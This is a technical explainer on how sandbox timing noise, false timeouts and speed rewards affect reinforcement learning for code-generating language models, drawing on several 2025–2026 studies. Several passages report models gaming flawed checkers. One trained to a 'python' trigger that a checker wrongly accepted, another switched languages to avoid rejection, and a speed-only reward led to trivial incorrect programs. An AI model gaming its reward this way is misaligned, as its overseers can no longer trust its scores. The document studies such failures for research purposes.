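The programs in the calibration also need to resemble the ones the team will judge. One line fitted well even though arithmetic, memory and input can all change by different amounts, probably in part because all the programs were in Python and ran in the same service. Python programs spend much of their time in the interpreter, whatever the algorithm, which makes them more alike than C++ programs would be. Chambon and colleagues expect that other languages would need their own calibration.

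A formula can't recover the full running time of a program stopped by a time limit. A program stopped at 10 seconds might have needed 11 seconds or an hour, so we can't tell from the recorded time whether it would finish within 10 seconds on a faster machine.

Even a good fit becomes outdated, so the team recommends a new one after a move to different machines, a sandbox upgrade or any lasting change in the service, and before evaluations that depend on timing. They considered sending a fixed set of programs through the service during training to detect drift. A few such programs would give noisy estimates, while many would take capacity from training and could slow the service being monitored.

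A team that copies a time limit from a contest usually can't time the same programs on the judge's machines and its own, because it has no access to the judge's. It can still set a limit by allowing the same multiple of the slowest correct reference solution's time as the setters did. Suppose the limit was 2 seconds and that solution took 0.8 seconds on the judge, a multiple of 2.5. If the solution takes 0.5 seconds in the training sandbox, the new limit is 1.25 seconds. The team should time the solution under the load and with the clock that it will use in training, since either can change the result as much as the processor does. If the judge's time for the reference solution is unknown, the team has to guess the multiple or infer it from which submissions the judge accepted and which timed out.

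## What random timeouts do to reinforcement learning

A program that times out at random may finish in time on its next run, unlike one that times out because the limit doesn't suit the hardware, so some of the damage averages out over a long training run. How much remains depends on which programs time out and how the rest of their group did.

### One false timeout among sixteen programs

Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times, and all 16 programs are correct and fast enough. If they all pass, every reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the group doesn't change the model. But if one program times out because its machine was busy, the average reward falls to 15/16, so that program gets an advantage of −0.94 and the other 15 get +0.06 each. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.24, turns these into −3.87 and +0.26.

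The update makes the timed-out answer less likely, including any reasoning that led to the program, and makes the other 15 slightly more likely. If all 16 answers use the same algorithm in much the same words, these effects largely cancel, and the update changes only the likelihood of incidental details such as variable names. But if the timed-out program was the only one with a different algorithm, the update discourages that algorithm even though nothing was wrong with it.

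The table shows how one false timeout affects groups of 16 with different numbers of correct programs. The figures in brackets include the division by the standard deviation.

| Correct programs | Timed-out program | Other correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 → −0.94 (0 → −3.87) | 0 → +0.06 (0 → +0.26) | – |
| 8 | +0.50 → −0.44 (+1.00 → −0.88) | +0.50 → +0.56 (+1.00 → +1.13) | −0.50 → −0.44 (−1.00 → −0.88) |
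| 1 | +0.94 → 0 (+3.87 → 0) | – | −0.06 → 0 (−0.26 → 0) |

Without the division, the timed-out program loses 0.94 in every case. When eight programs are correct, the update is still mostly right, because it favours seven correct programs and discourages eight wrong ones. When all 16 are correct, the model learns only from the error. When one is correct, the timeout erases a rare success on a hard problem, and the model learns nothing from the group.

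The division makes the error on the easy problem almost four times as large as the advantage a correct program normally gets on a problem that half the programs solve. Chambon and colleagues left the division out partly because a single timing fluctuation can make one program's reward differ from the rest.

Such groups needn't be rare. If each correct program has a 1% chance of a false timeout, independently of the others, 15% of groups of 16 correct programs contain at least one false timeout. In the earlier example, a system that counted missing results as timeouts would reject about one in seven correct programs, and 91% of these groups would contain an error.

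All-correct groups also become more common as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, notes that some training methods drop groups whose rewards are all the same. On easy problems, this filter removes groups whose verdicts are all accurate and keeps those with a false timeout.

### The average effect

Suppose every correct program has the same chance $f$ of a false timeout, whatever its running time. Its expected reward falls from 1 to $1-f$, while a program with wrong output still gets 0. If a share $c$ of the group is correct, the expected advantages are

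$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{correct}}] = (1-f)(1-c), \qquad \mathbb{E}[A_{\text{wrong}}] = -(1-f)\,c .$$

With true verdicts, the average advantages of correct and incorrect programs would be $1-c$ and $-c$, where $c$ is the fraction of programs in the group that are correct. False timeouts shrink both by the same factor without changing their signs, so a 5% rate of false timeouts weakens the average push towards correct programs by 5%. In an all-correct group, $c = 1$ and the average is zero, because all the programs are equally likely to time out. Individual updates still move the model in arbitrary directions, so training needs more updates for the noise to average out.

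False acceptances weaken the push too. If programs that should fail pass with probability $a$, the factor becomes

$$J = 1 - f - a ,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. At $J = 0$ the verdicts contain no information, and below zero training favours bad programs. Timing noise alone is unlikely to push $J$ that low, because a program with wrong output fails however fast it runs. Only programs that should have exceeded the limit can gain from a false acceptance.

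*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the public Noisy-RL code, models this factor's effect over a whole GRPO run. In the model, as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast accuracy rises but not its final level. At $J = 0.5$, training takes roughly twice as many steps. The result assumes small steps and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many training recipes include such a penalty, and noise then also lowers the final accuracy, because it weakens the reward but not the penalty.

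Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noisy rewards also changes the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad programs to $J/\sigma$. As the model masters a problem, nearly every program passes, so $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero and the division magnifies the few real failures that remain. With false timeouts, $\sigma$ levels off at $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ instead. Rad and colleagues find that late in training the share of bad programs then falls as $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

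### An unintended reward for speed

The chance of a false timeout rises steeply as a correct program's running time approaches the limit, so it usually differs between correct programs. In the earlier example with a 2-second limit, three tests and 8% noise, a program that needs 0.5 seconds per test almost never times out, while one that needs 1.8 seconds times out 23% of the time.

If all the programs in a group are correct and program $i$ times out with probability $f_i$, its expected advantage is

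$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \bar f - f_i ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the group's average. Programs that time out less often than average get a positive advantage. In a group with eight programs at 0.5 seconds and eight at 1.8 seconds, the fast ones average +0.11 and the slow ones −0.11. That gap is almost a quarter of the gap of 1 between a correct program and a wrong one. Training therefore favours speed, although nobody wrote speed into the reward and all 16 programs meet the limit.

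The effect disappears for programs that finish well below the limit. Programs that need 0.5 and 1.4 seconds both pass practically every time, so training doesn't distinguish them. If the model learns to leave a wider margin, false timeouts should also become rarer during training, though this follows from the formula and is not an experimental result.

A team that wants its programs to run reliably within the limit might welcome this side effect. But it favours the programs that a busy machine slows least, which may not be the fastest on a quiet machine. If other jobs are competing for memory, a program that normally takes 1.6 seconds but makes many memory lookups may time out more often than one that normally spends 1.8 seconds on arithmetic.

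*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that errors that always affect outputs with a certain property can delay training, stop its progress early or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. Models can learn to avoid a property that a checker wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model switched to Chinese. A timeout rate that rises with running time is a milder error of the same kind, because slower programs fail more often but not always.

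The worst outcomes in the survey come from false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger. In one arithmetic experiment, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python" resulted in 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for normal training. Timing noise gives a model much less to exploit, because a program still has to print the right output. At most, the model could learn that a slow algorithm sometimes passes.

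### Experiments that flip verdicts on purpose

Researchers measure the effect of wrong verdicts by changing the results of a checker they trust at a chosen rate. Rad and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts each. They trained for two passes through the data, or 1,410 steps, then tested the model on 594 other problems. Each result is an average of five runs.

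| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | $J$ | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model solved about 12.8% before training. The setting with 70% false rejections and no false acceptances most resembles false timeouts, though its rate is far higher than a working sandbox should produce. The model still gained 3.2 percentage points in that setting, compared with 8.0 under true verdicts. Rad and colleagues report no setting with a low rate of false rejections alone, so the effect of, say, a 2% rate has to be inferred.

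False rejections did less damage than false acceptances at the same $J$, which the $J/\sigma$ formula may explain. When most programs fail anyway, false rejections make passes even rarer, so $\sigma$ is small and dividing by it gives each remaining pass more weight. False acceptances increase $\sigma$, so each pass gets less weight. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula predicts that learning will start at 52% of its normal speed with the false rejections and 23% with the false acceptances. The measured gains were 40% and 23% of the gain under true verdicts. The match for false acceptances is probably partly luck, since real problems vary widely in difficulty.

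Accuracy rose throughout training in every setting with a positive $J$, as the theory predicts. But training lasted only two passes through the data, too short to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

#### Scattered errors and errors that hit a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the arrangement of the errors matters. They trained the models Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped pass and fail verdicts with a probability of 10%, either for each test separately or for larger blocks. The table gives the models' final scores on 90 other problems, with no verdicts flipped.

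| What each random error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests of all rollouts in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all rollouts in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests of one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test of one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping whole groups barely changed Qwen3 8B's score, while scattered errors lowered it by two to three points. In further runs with whole-group flips, the model's average score stayed within one point of normal at rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40% and above. These results are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, and most of the other types of error were tested in only one or two runs.

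Flipping every verdict in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to 10% of groups, the expected advantages are $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times their true values, and the rollouts in each group are ranked either correctly or exactly backwards. Errors scattered across groups at the same rate give each rollout the same expected reward as whole-group flips do, but they can also leave the ranking within a group partly wrong.

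An answer without a properly marked block of code always got a reward of −0.25, so the model could learn the format from reliable feedback even when half the test results were flipped. Plesner and colleagues can't fully separate this improvement in formatting from better programming.

#### Does noise only slow learning?

Other studies are less reassuring than these two. Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the disagreement to the type of error. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, although they also lower the accuracy a model reaches in a fixed number of steps. One study that called noisy data destructive used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded the same mistake each time. Replacing all the labels this way lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, and replacing 10% lowered it by 1.5 points.

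Tolerance to wrong rewards also depends on the model. In a mathematics experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% when none were, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so Qwen's apparent tolerance may not be typical.

### How timing errors differ from random flips

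Artificial reward flips usually affect every program at the same rate. Timing errors mostly turn passes into timeouts, and they concentrate on programs near the time limit and on problems with many large tests. An average error rate of 2% could mean that nearly every program has a 2% risk, or that most programs have no risk while programs for a few problems wrongly fail half the time. In the second case, the expected push towards correct programs would be half as strong as normal on those few problems, and training on the rest would proceed as usual.

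Random flips also occur independently on each attempt. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts them with weak tests, which accept the same kind of wrong program each time the problem comes up. A busy machine can cause random timing errors, while an unsuitable time limit can cause errors that recur.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests how much lasting false rejections can hurt training, although the rejections in it came from output checking, not timing. The team collected 1,200 problems on which an exact-match checker rejected even the reference solution, for instance because several answers were valid. Training Qwen3-8B on these problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 25.1% to 27.2% with the exact-match checker, and to 33.2% with checkers that accepted any valid answer. On a larger set of 26,000 problems, where only about a tenth needed such checkers, the scores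 were 37.2% with exact matching and 38.2% with the other checkers.

If every correct program for a problem exceeds the time limit, all the rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to training. If only a few unusually fast ones finish in time, the model learns only from those.

Errors on the same problem may also occur together. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group of mathematical answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, so eight rollouts provided only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones. These errors came from notation such as fractions and square roots, so the figure doesn't apply directly to timeouts. But programs for the same problem run against the same tests and time limit, so their timeouts are likely to be correlated too.

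### Bursts and silent slowdowns

When a busy period slows a whole group, the effect depends on how many programs time out. If all 16 do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This does less harm than the reversed groups in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues. By their analysis, if such timeouts erase a share $a$ of groups at random, the expected advantages are multiplied by $1-a$.

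If the burst times out only half of 16 correct programs, the group looks like a half-solved problem, with advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the timeouts are random, these advantages are as large as those from a problem that really was half solved, but they don't reflect any difference between the programs. If the slower programs are the ones that time out, the burst acts as a stricter time limit. A 20% slowdown turns a 2-second limit into one of 1.67 seconds for every problem in the batch. This effect doesn't average out across the batch, because it penalizes slower programs in many groups.

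#### Thirteen training runs on the remote service

Chambon and colleagues found four short bursts of local reruns across 13 runs of 10,000 steps each, six with a 32-billion-parameter model and seven with a 7-billion-parameter one. They excluded the first 1,000 steps because the models were still learning to format their code correctly. The remote service normally resolved about 98% to 99% of rollouts without help from the local sandbox, but that share fell below 90% during the bursts. Two of the bursts occurred in the same 32-billion-parameter run and together took up about 3.7% of its training. The return in the table is the average reward per rollout over the burst or the run.

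| Model and steps | Lowest share resolved remotely | Highest timeout rate | Mean return in the burst | Mean return in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, 9,240–9,310 | 54.3% | 14.1% | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| 32 billion, 9,720–10,000 | 63.5% | 10.1% | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| 7 billion, 4,160–4,220 | 79.9% | 4.7% | −0.49 | −0.31 |
| 7 billion, 5,310–5,390 | 80.9% | 5.2% | −0.64 | −0.33 |

The return fell in all four bursts. In the worst one, it fell by about twice the normal standard deviation of the logged returns in that run and stayed low on average over eight consecutive log entries, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Other runs with the same configuration had no bursts, which suggests that the service caused them, not the reward or the model.

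At the worst logged step, 6.3% of results were inconclusive, meaning the system couldn't read them as a normal verdict. The cause was not an ordinary outage, and the service reported no explicit infrastructure errors at that step. A monitor that counted only those errors would have missed the problem.

These runs used speed rewards, which affects what the drop in return means. When the remote service gave no usable result on a speed test and the local sandbox then ran the program successfully, the system still recorded a 10-second timeout, so this rule created some of the timeouts. A timeout on a speed test made a program look slower but didn't make it count as incorrect. On correctness tests, the system kept the local verdict.

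Pass/fail training with the same safeguard for correctness tests might have lost much less reward in the same burst. Without the safeguard, it could have lost more, because a correct program would lose its whole reward if one missing result counted as a timeout. Failures can also arrive suddenly and affect many programs at once in pass/fail training, but the fall from +0.34 to +0.02 doesn't predict how much reward a pass/fail run would lose.

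#### Two runs with the same settings

A second run used the same model, data, reward and settings as the run with the worst bursts, but had almost no visible failures. Its returns were noisier than the other run's between steps 1,000 and 9,000, before the bursts began.

| | Run with few visible failures | Run with late bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest share resolved remotely | 95.1% | 54.3% |
| Average rate of local reruns | 0.0003% | 0.77% |
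| Mean return, steps 1,000–9,000 | −0.14 | +0.34 |
| Standard deviation of the return | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Average pass rate after step 1,000 | 45% | 68% |

One possible explanation is a silent slowdown, in which the service keeps returning normal verdicts but the recorded times become longer or more variable. Failure rates would then look normal while the speed reward changed. Chambon and colleagues say the comparison doesn't prove this. Rollouts can reach the training process in a different order in each run, and small early differences in what a model tries can grow. The two runs' pass rates also differed from early in training, so the models may have learned differently. The fixed test programs the team considered using to detect drift could have helped separate these explanations.

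An unnoticed slowdown should matter less in pass/fail training than in training that rewards speed. If every program takes 20% longer, all the recorded times change, but under a 10-second limit only programs that normally need between 8.3 and 10 seconds get a different verdict. Chambon and colleagues also consider small timing changes secondary when the reward depends only on passing. With a tight limit, more programs would be at risk of timing out, and a team that stored only verdicts could not tell whether a change in the programs or the machines had lowered the pass rate.

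## Rewards that depend on running time itself

Most timing noise doesn't affect pass/fail rewards because most correct programs finish well within the time limit. A speed reward also depends on how fast a correct program runs, so any error in the recorded time can change the reward.

Suppose all 16 rollouts for a problem contain the same correct program, which needs 0.5 seconds. Under a 2-second limit they all earn 1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 minus a tenth of the recorded time in seconds. If the recorded times range from 0.45 to 0.55 seconds, the rewards range from 0.955 to 0.945, and training favours some rollouts over others even though their programs are identical. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation would make these tiny differences as large as those between right and wrong programs on a problem that half the rollouts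 solve.

Real errors can be much larger. Chambon and colleagues cite earlier work on PIE, a dataset of edits that speed up C++ programs, in which noise made code look 1.91 times as fast as identical code.

### Ranking programs against human solutions

A running time of 0.1 seconds may be slow for one problem and excellent for another. Chambon and colleagues therefore rank each generated program among human solutions to the same problem, as they did when testing the sandboxes. Its percentile on speed test $t$ is

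$$p_t = \frac{\text{position} - 1}{n_t - 1},$$

where position 1 is the fastest and $n_t$ is the number of human solutions plus one. They average $p_t$ over the problem's speed tests, then rank this average among the human solutions' own averages.

A program counts at p50 if it is correct and its final rank is in the fastest 50%. The cutoff is 30% at p30 and 10% at p10, and at p100 the program only has to be correct. A timeout on a speed test worsens a program's rank but doesn't make it incorrect. A model's score is the share of its programs that count, based on 20 programs for each of the 302 test problems.

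Averaging over about 120 speed tests per problem removes much of the noise. The team compared 17 ways of combining the tests and chose the plain average of the percentiles. Across reruns on the remote service, a program's average percentile had a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with about 11 in the local sandbox. Strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart on average.

### Paying for raw seconds

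The simplest speed reward uses seconds directly. Chambon and colleagues tested

$$R = c + m(\bar d) - 1,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, $\bar d$ is the average time per test, and $m$ converts that time into a number between 0 and 1. The linear version is $m = 1 - \bar d/10$, so a correct program that averages 1 second earns 0.9. The logarithmic version, $m = (1 - \log_{10} \bar d)/3$, gives more weight to differences between short times.

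They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, the study's 7-billion-parameter model, for 10,000 steps with each reward.

| Reward and tests | Correct (p100) | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Raw speed, original tests, linear | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Raw speed, original tests, logarithmic | 43.2% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Correctness, with added correctness and speed tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
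| Raw speed, speed tests, linear | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Raw speed, speed tests, logarithmic | 42.5% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Top-30% ranking, speed tests | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

Repeated training runs suggest that two single runs must differ by about 2 points at p50 for the difference to be statistically significant. By that standard, rewarding raw speed on the original tests had no detectable effect at p50, while the top-30% ranking reward had a large effect.

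The original tests are too short for this kind of reward. They take 0.088 seconds on average, so a program that halves that time gains only 0.004 in reward under the linear version. The logarithmic version raises that gain to 0.1, but it also magnifies timing errors, so an average time measured 10 milliseconds too high lowers the reward by 0.016 instead of 0.001.

The speed tests take 0.334 seconds on average, and the slowest 5% take more than 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.145 seconds for the original tests. Adding the longer tests and extra correctness tests raised p50 from 18.0% to 20.6% without any reward for speed. Rewarding raw speed on the longer tests then added at most 1.1 points, which is within the noise, and lowered correctness by about 4 points. The ranking reward added 10.7 points and left correctness almost unchanged.

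The formula may explain the loss of correctness, because a wrong program that runs very fast earns almost 0, about as much as a correct program that averages 10 seconds. In the paper's main text, the speed part applies only to correct programs, but the formula in the appendix doesn't include that condition.

*RLPF* (2026), a separate study of training on performance feedback, reports similar problems. It describes a reward for running time alone as sparse and noisy, because running time is useful only once a program is correct and its scale depends on the task. When a model was trained for correctness alone, 36.6% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward combined correctness and performance.

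Rewarding the speedup over an existing program also puts different problems on the same scale. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model rewrites a C++ program, and a correct rewrite earns the original's running time divided by its own, so a copy earns 1 and a program twice as fast earns 2. With a real clock, a delay while timing the original would make every rewrite look faster. The ratio also has no upper limit, so one large error could outweigh many accurate rewards. The study avoids these errors by measuring running time on a simulated processor, which gives the same result each time a program is run.

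### How the top-30% reward works

The ranking reward in the table is +1 for a program that is correct and has an average percentile of 30% or lower on the speed tests. Every other program earns −1, including correct ones that are too slow. Each speed test can run for up to 10 seconds, and the ranking happens afterwards.

Because the reward has a threshold, timing noise again matters mainly for borderline programs. But this threshold is set among the human solutions' ranks, where many generated programs may be close to it, whereas a 10-second limit is far above most running times. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a correct program with a true average percentile of 28% misses the reward in about 25% of runs, and one at 20% almost never misses it. With the local sandbox's standard deviation of 11 points, the program at 20% would miss it in about 18%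 of runs.

The training threshold isn't quite the same as p30. Training uses the average percentile itself, while the evaluation score that the team later reported ranks that average among the human averages. The two measures rank human solutions in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.97), but their values differ by 12.7 points on average.

#### A tight limit works almost as well

A reward can also encourage speed through a time limit instead of a ranking. Chambon and colleagues kept only speed tests that human solutions finish in less than 2 seconds on average, and gave each program 0.5 seconds per test. A correct program earned the reward if no more than 10% of these tests timed out. The model reached 29.2% at p50 and 46.9% for correctness. A 0.5-second limit on all the speed tests gave 29.4% and 47.3%. Both p50 scores are about 2 points below the ranking reward's, but a gap that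 small is hard to confirm with single runs. With a 2-second limit, p50 was only 22.1%.

The tolerance for timeouts protects programs from isolated delays. With 120 tests, 12 can time out without costing a program its reward.

Stricter time limits can reduce correctness. When the team set each test's limit at a chosen percentile of the human times on that test, correctness was 17% to 27% lower than with other speed rewards at the same stage of training. Different human solutions may be fastest on different tests, so a program may have to match several of them at once. Too few programs succeeded, and the team stopped these runs after 5,000 steps because so many groups had no differences in reward.

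#### What the faster programs do

The gains also appeared in larger models. Compared with correctness-only training on the original tests, the top-30% reward raised p50 from 21.1% to 39.6% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 30.7% to 50.4% for Meta's CWM 32B. On LiveCodeBench, though, the same reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness from 44.2% to 40.6%. The team points out that this evaluation ignores timeouts, so faster programs get no credit for finishing within a limit.

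To see what CWM 32B had learned, the team compared the fastest of 20 programs from each version of the model on every problem. The version trained for speed produced the faster program in 200 of the 224 pairs with a clear difference in speed. Another language model then classified the reasons. Among the pairs it could classify, the speed-trained version was faster because of quicker input and output in 47%, small savings such as tighter loops in 34%, and an algorithm that scales better to large inputs in 13%.

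Rewarding a model for fast code can teach it about its sandbox as well as about algorithms. For example, speeding up input and output saves more time where system calls are slow, so part of the speedup could shrink or grow in another sandbox.

### Choosing problems with a spread of running times

If every test for a problem takes little longer than starting Python, ranking programs by speed mainly measures noise. Chambon and colleagues therefore chose training problems by how much the running time varies from test to test. They average the human solutions' times on each test, then compute

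$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{interquartile range of the test averages}}{\text{median of the test averages}} .$$

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values, so a few unusually slow tests hardly affect it. A problem qualifies if the spread is at least 0.3. One problem that qualified had a spread of 0.74 and a median of 99 milliseconds. One that did not qualify had a spread of 0.01, with every test taking close to 65 milliseconds.

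The original tests met this standard on at most 3.8% of problems, the added correctness tests on 15.2%, and the speed tests on 48.2%. The team could have measured the spread between human solutions instead, but that would depend on which solutions the dataset contained. If they all used the same algorithm, the spread would be small even for a problem with plenty of room for improvement.

To test the selection, the team trained for 5,000 steps on each of three sets of 1,000 problems. In the mixed set, 478 problems had enough spread. The scores are for p30.

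| Reward | Enough spread | Mixed | Too little spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, including on speed tests | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.5-second limit, tests under 2 seconds | 10.4% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 0.5-second limit, tests under 100,000 characters | 9.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Top-30% ranking | 16.1% | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The ranking reward lost almost half of its score on problems without enough spread in running times, and ended only 0.8 points above correctness training on the same problems. Ranking still requires labeling some programs fast and others slow on these problems, even if the differences come mostly from noise.

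Noise may be only part of the reason, and flat problems may also offer fewer chances to learn a faster algorithm. The flat training set resembled the test set less, because all 302 test problems had enough spread. This mismatch alone probably had little effect, since correctness training lost only one point. But the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy rewards from that of a lack of useful examples.

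### Continuous, bucketed and binary rewards

The table compares some of the ways Chambon and colleagues tried turning a ranking into a reward with the 7-billion-parameter model. The bucketed reward rounds a program's rank to one of ten levels, while the binary rewards depend only on whether the program meets the 30% threshold.

| Reward | Wrong program | Correct program | Correct (p100) | p50 | p30 |
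|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, slow programs count as failures | −1 | −1 or 1 | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Binary, slow programs earn 0 | −1 | 0 or 1 | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Bucketed | −1 | 0 to 1, in steps | 47.1% | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Continuous | −1 | 0 to 1 | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Continuous, narrower range | −1 | 0.5 to 1 | 46.4% | 21.4% | 10.4% |
| Average of correctness and speed | −1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
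| Speed only | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show why a speed reward needs a correctness gate, a rule that gives no credit for speed unless the program is correct. When the team averaged correctness and speed, a fast wrong program earned 0, the same as a slow correct one, and correctness fell by more than 10 points. When the reward was speed alone, the model stopped producing correct programs, probably because a program that does very little work can be very fast.

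Among the rewards with a gate, the coarser ones did better. Chambon and colleagues believe buckets filter out part of the timing noise before it reaches the model. In the cleanest comparison, between two rewards that both range from 0 to 1, p50 was 27.5% with the bucketed reward and 24.3% with the continuous one. But another table in the paper lists 25.4% for what appears to be the same bucketed reward, which would make the difference too small to trust.

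Buckets don't necessarily reduce noise, however. Suppose the noise in a program's rank has a standard deviation of 3 points. The noise in its continuous reward then has a standard deviation of 0.03. With bucketed rewards, a program in the middle of a 10-point bucket gets the same reward about nine times in ten, but one near an edge can gain or lose 0.1 at random. If programs are equally likely to lie anywhere in a bucket, the overall standard deviation is about 0.04, which is higher than without buckets, and the noise is concentrated on fewer programs.

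The size of the reward for being faster may explain more. A program that improves from the 35th percentile to the 25th gains 0.1 under the continuous reward. Under a binary reward whose threshold it crosses, it gains 1 if slow correct programs earn 0, and 2 if they count as failures. Narrowing the continuous range from 0–1 to 0.5–1 halves both the noise and the reward for being faster, and lowered p50 by almost 3 points. The threshold in the binary rewards is also close to what the evaluation measures.

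Adding known delays to recorded times could test these explanations. The team suggests adding 5 to 50 milliseconds to each duration and comparing how different rewards respond, but did not have time to run this experiment.

The choice of reward mattered less for CWM 32B. With slow programs counted as failures, the binary reward reached 50.4% at p50 and a bucketed version reached 49.3%. Even the average of correctness and speed reached 49.9%, though correctness was about 2 points lower.

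### Afterburner and repeated improvement

In these experiments, the model wrote each program from the problem statement alone. *Afterburner* (Du and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model an existing program, that program's measured performance, and an instruction to reduce running time or memory use or to improve an "integral" score. The model reasons about the code and writes a new version. A sandbox called Monolith measures the new version's performance, and the best-performing version becomes the starting point for the next round.

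The model can therefore respond to measurements and improve one part at a time. But keeping the version with the best measurement favours versions that were timed as faster by chance. Suppose eight versions are equally fast and their measured times vary by 9%, as repeated runs did on average on the remote service that Chambon and colleagues used. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the fastest of the eight measurements will be about 13% below the true time on average. The loop would record an improvement that had not happened, and later versions would have to beat a time that was too low. Measuring the chosen version again before passing its time to the next round would remove this bias.

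Chambon and colleagues describe the training reward in *Afterburner* as a weighted sum of format, correctness and efficiency, in which a program earns efficiency credit only if its output is correct. They note that the training made programs more efficient overall but raised the share of programs slower than every human solution from 0.33% to 7.33%. These figures come from a different task and benchmark, so they don't show which approach is less affected by noise.

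### Changes to training

Speed rewards also leave more groups without a useful comparison. At the start of one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, all programs within 40% to 50% of groups scored the same under a binary speed reward, usually because none earned it. Chambon and colleagues changed GRPO to handle this and the timing noise. The paper's main text reports measured effects for two of the changes below.

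| Change | Purpose | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per problem | Find at least one rewarded program more often, and estimate the group average better | – |
| Larger training batches | Average out errors in individual rewards | 10–25% in correctness, up to 35% at p50 and 60% at p30 |
| No division by the standard deviation | Avoid giving one timing error extra weight | – |
| Discarding results more than 30 steps old | Avoid mixing times from different service conditions | 5% |

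The gains are relative, so a 60% gain would raise a p30 score from 10% to 16%. Larger batches also improved correctness, so part of their benefit is unrelated to timing. Still, the greater gains at p30 fit the explanation that noisy, infrequent rewards need more averaging.

More rollouts help most on problems where success is rare. If 8% of the model's programs for a problem would earn the reward, a group of eight has a 49% chance of containing at least one of them, and a group of 16 has a 74% chance.

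The team runs a problem's rollouts at about the same time, so they usually share service conditions. It never reuses old rewards from a replay buffer (a store of earlier results), and it balances the machines that generate programs with those that update the model so that results don't wait long in a queue.

The speed tests increased total training time by about 25%, and ranking the results added less than 5% more. Even after 7,000 steps, which took about as long as 10,000 steps of ordinary training, the model with the top-30% reward reached 17.6% at p30, compared with 7.7%.

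### How 15 milliseconds changed the scores

Scores such as p10 compare new running times with stored human times, which Chambon and colleagues first convert with the affine correction, a multiplier plus a fixed offset. To see how much the correction matters, they varied only the offset, using the same programs from CWM 32B and their recorded times. The table shows p10 scores for ordinary correctness training and for three versions trained with speed rewards.

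| Offset | Ordinary training | Three versions trained for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 ms | 38.8% | 55.8–57.8% |
| About 42 ms | 9.2% | 21.8–22.2% |
| 34.4 ms | 1.2% | 3.9–4.2% |

Lowering the offset by 15 milliseconds reduced the baseline's score from 38.8% to 1.2% without changing any program. An offset change of this size is realistic, since the fitted value fell from 53 to 38 milliseconds between two of the team's calibrations. With the multiplier at 0.70, a stored human time of 0.1 seconds becomes 120 milliseconds with the highest offset and 105 with the lowest. A generated program that takes 110 milliseconds is therefore faster than the human solution with the highest offset but slower with the lowest. The fastest human times are often this short, so p10 is especially sensitive to the offset.

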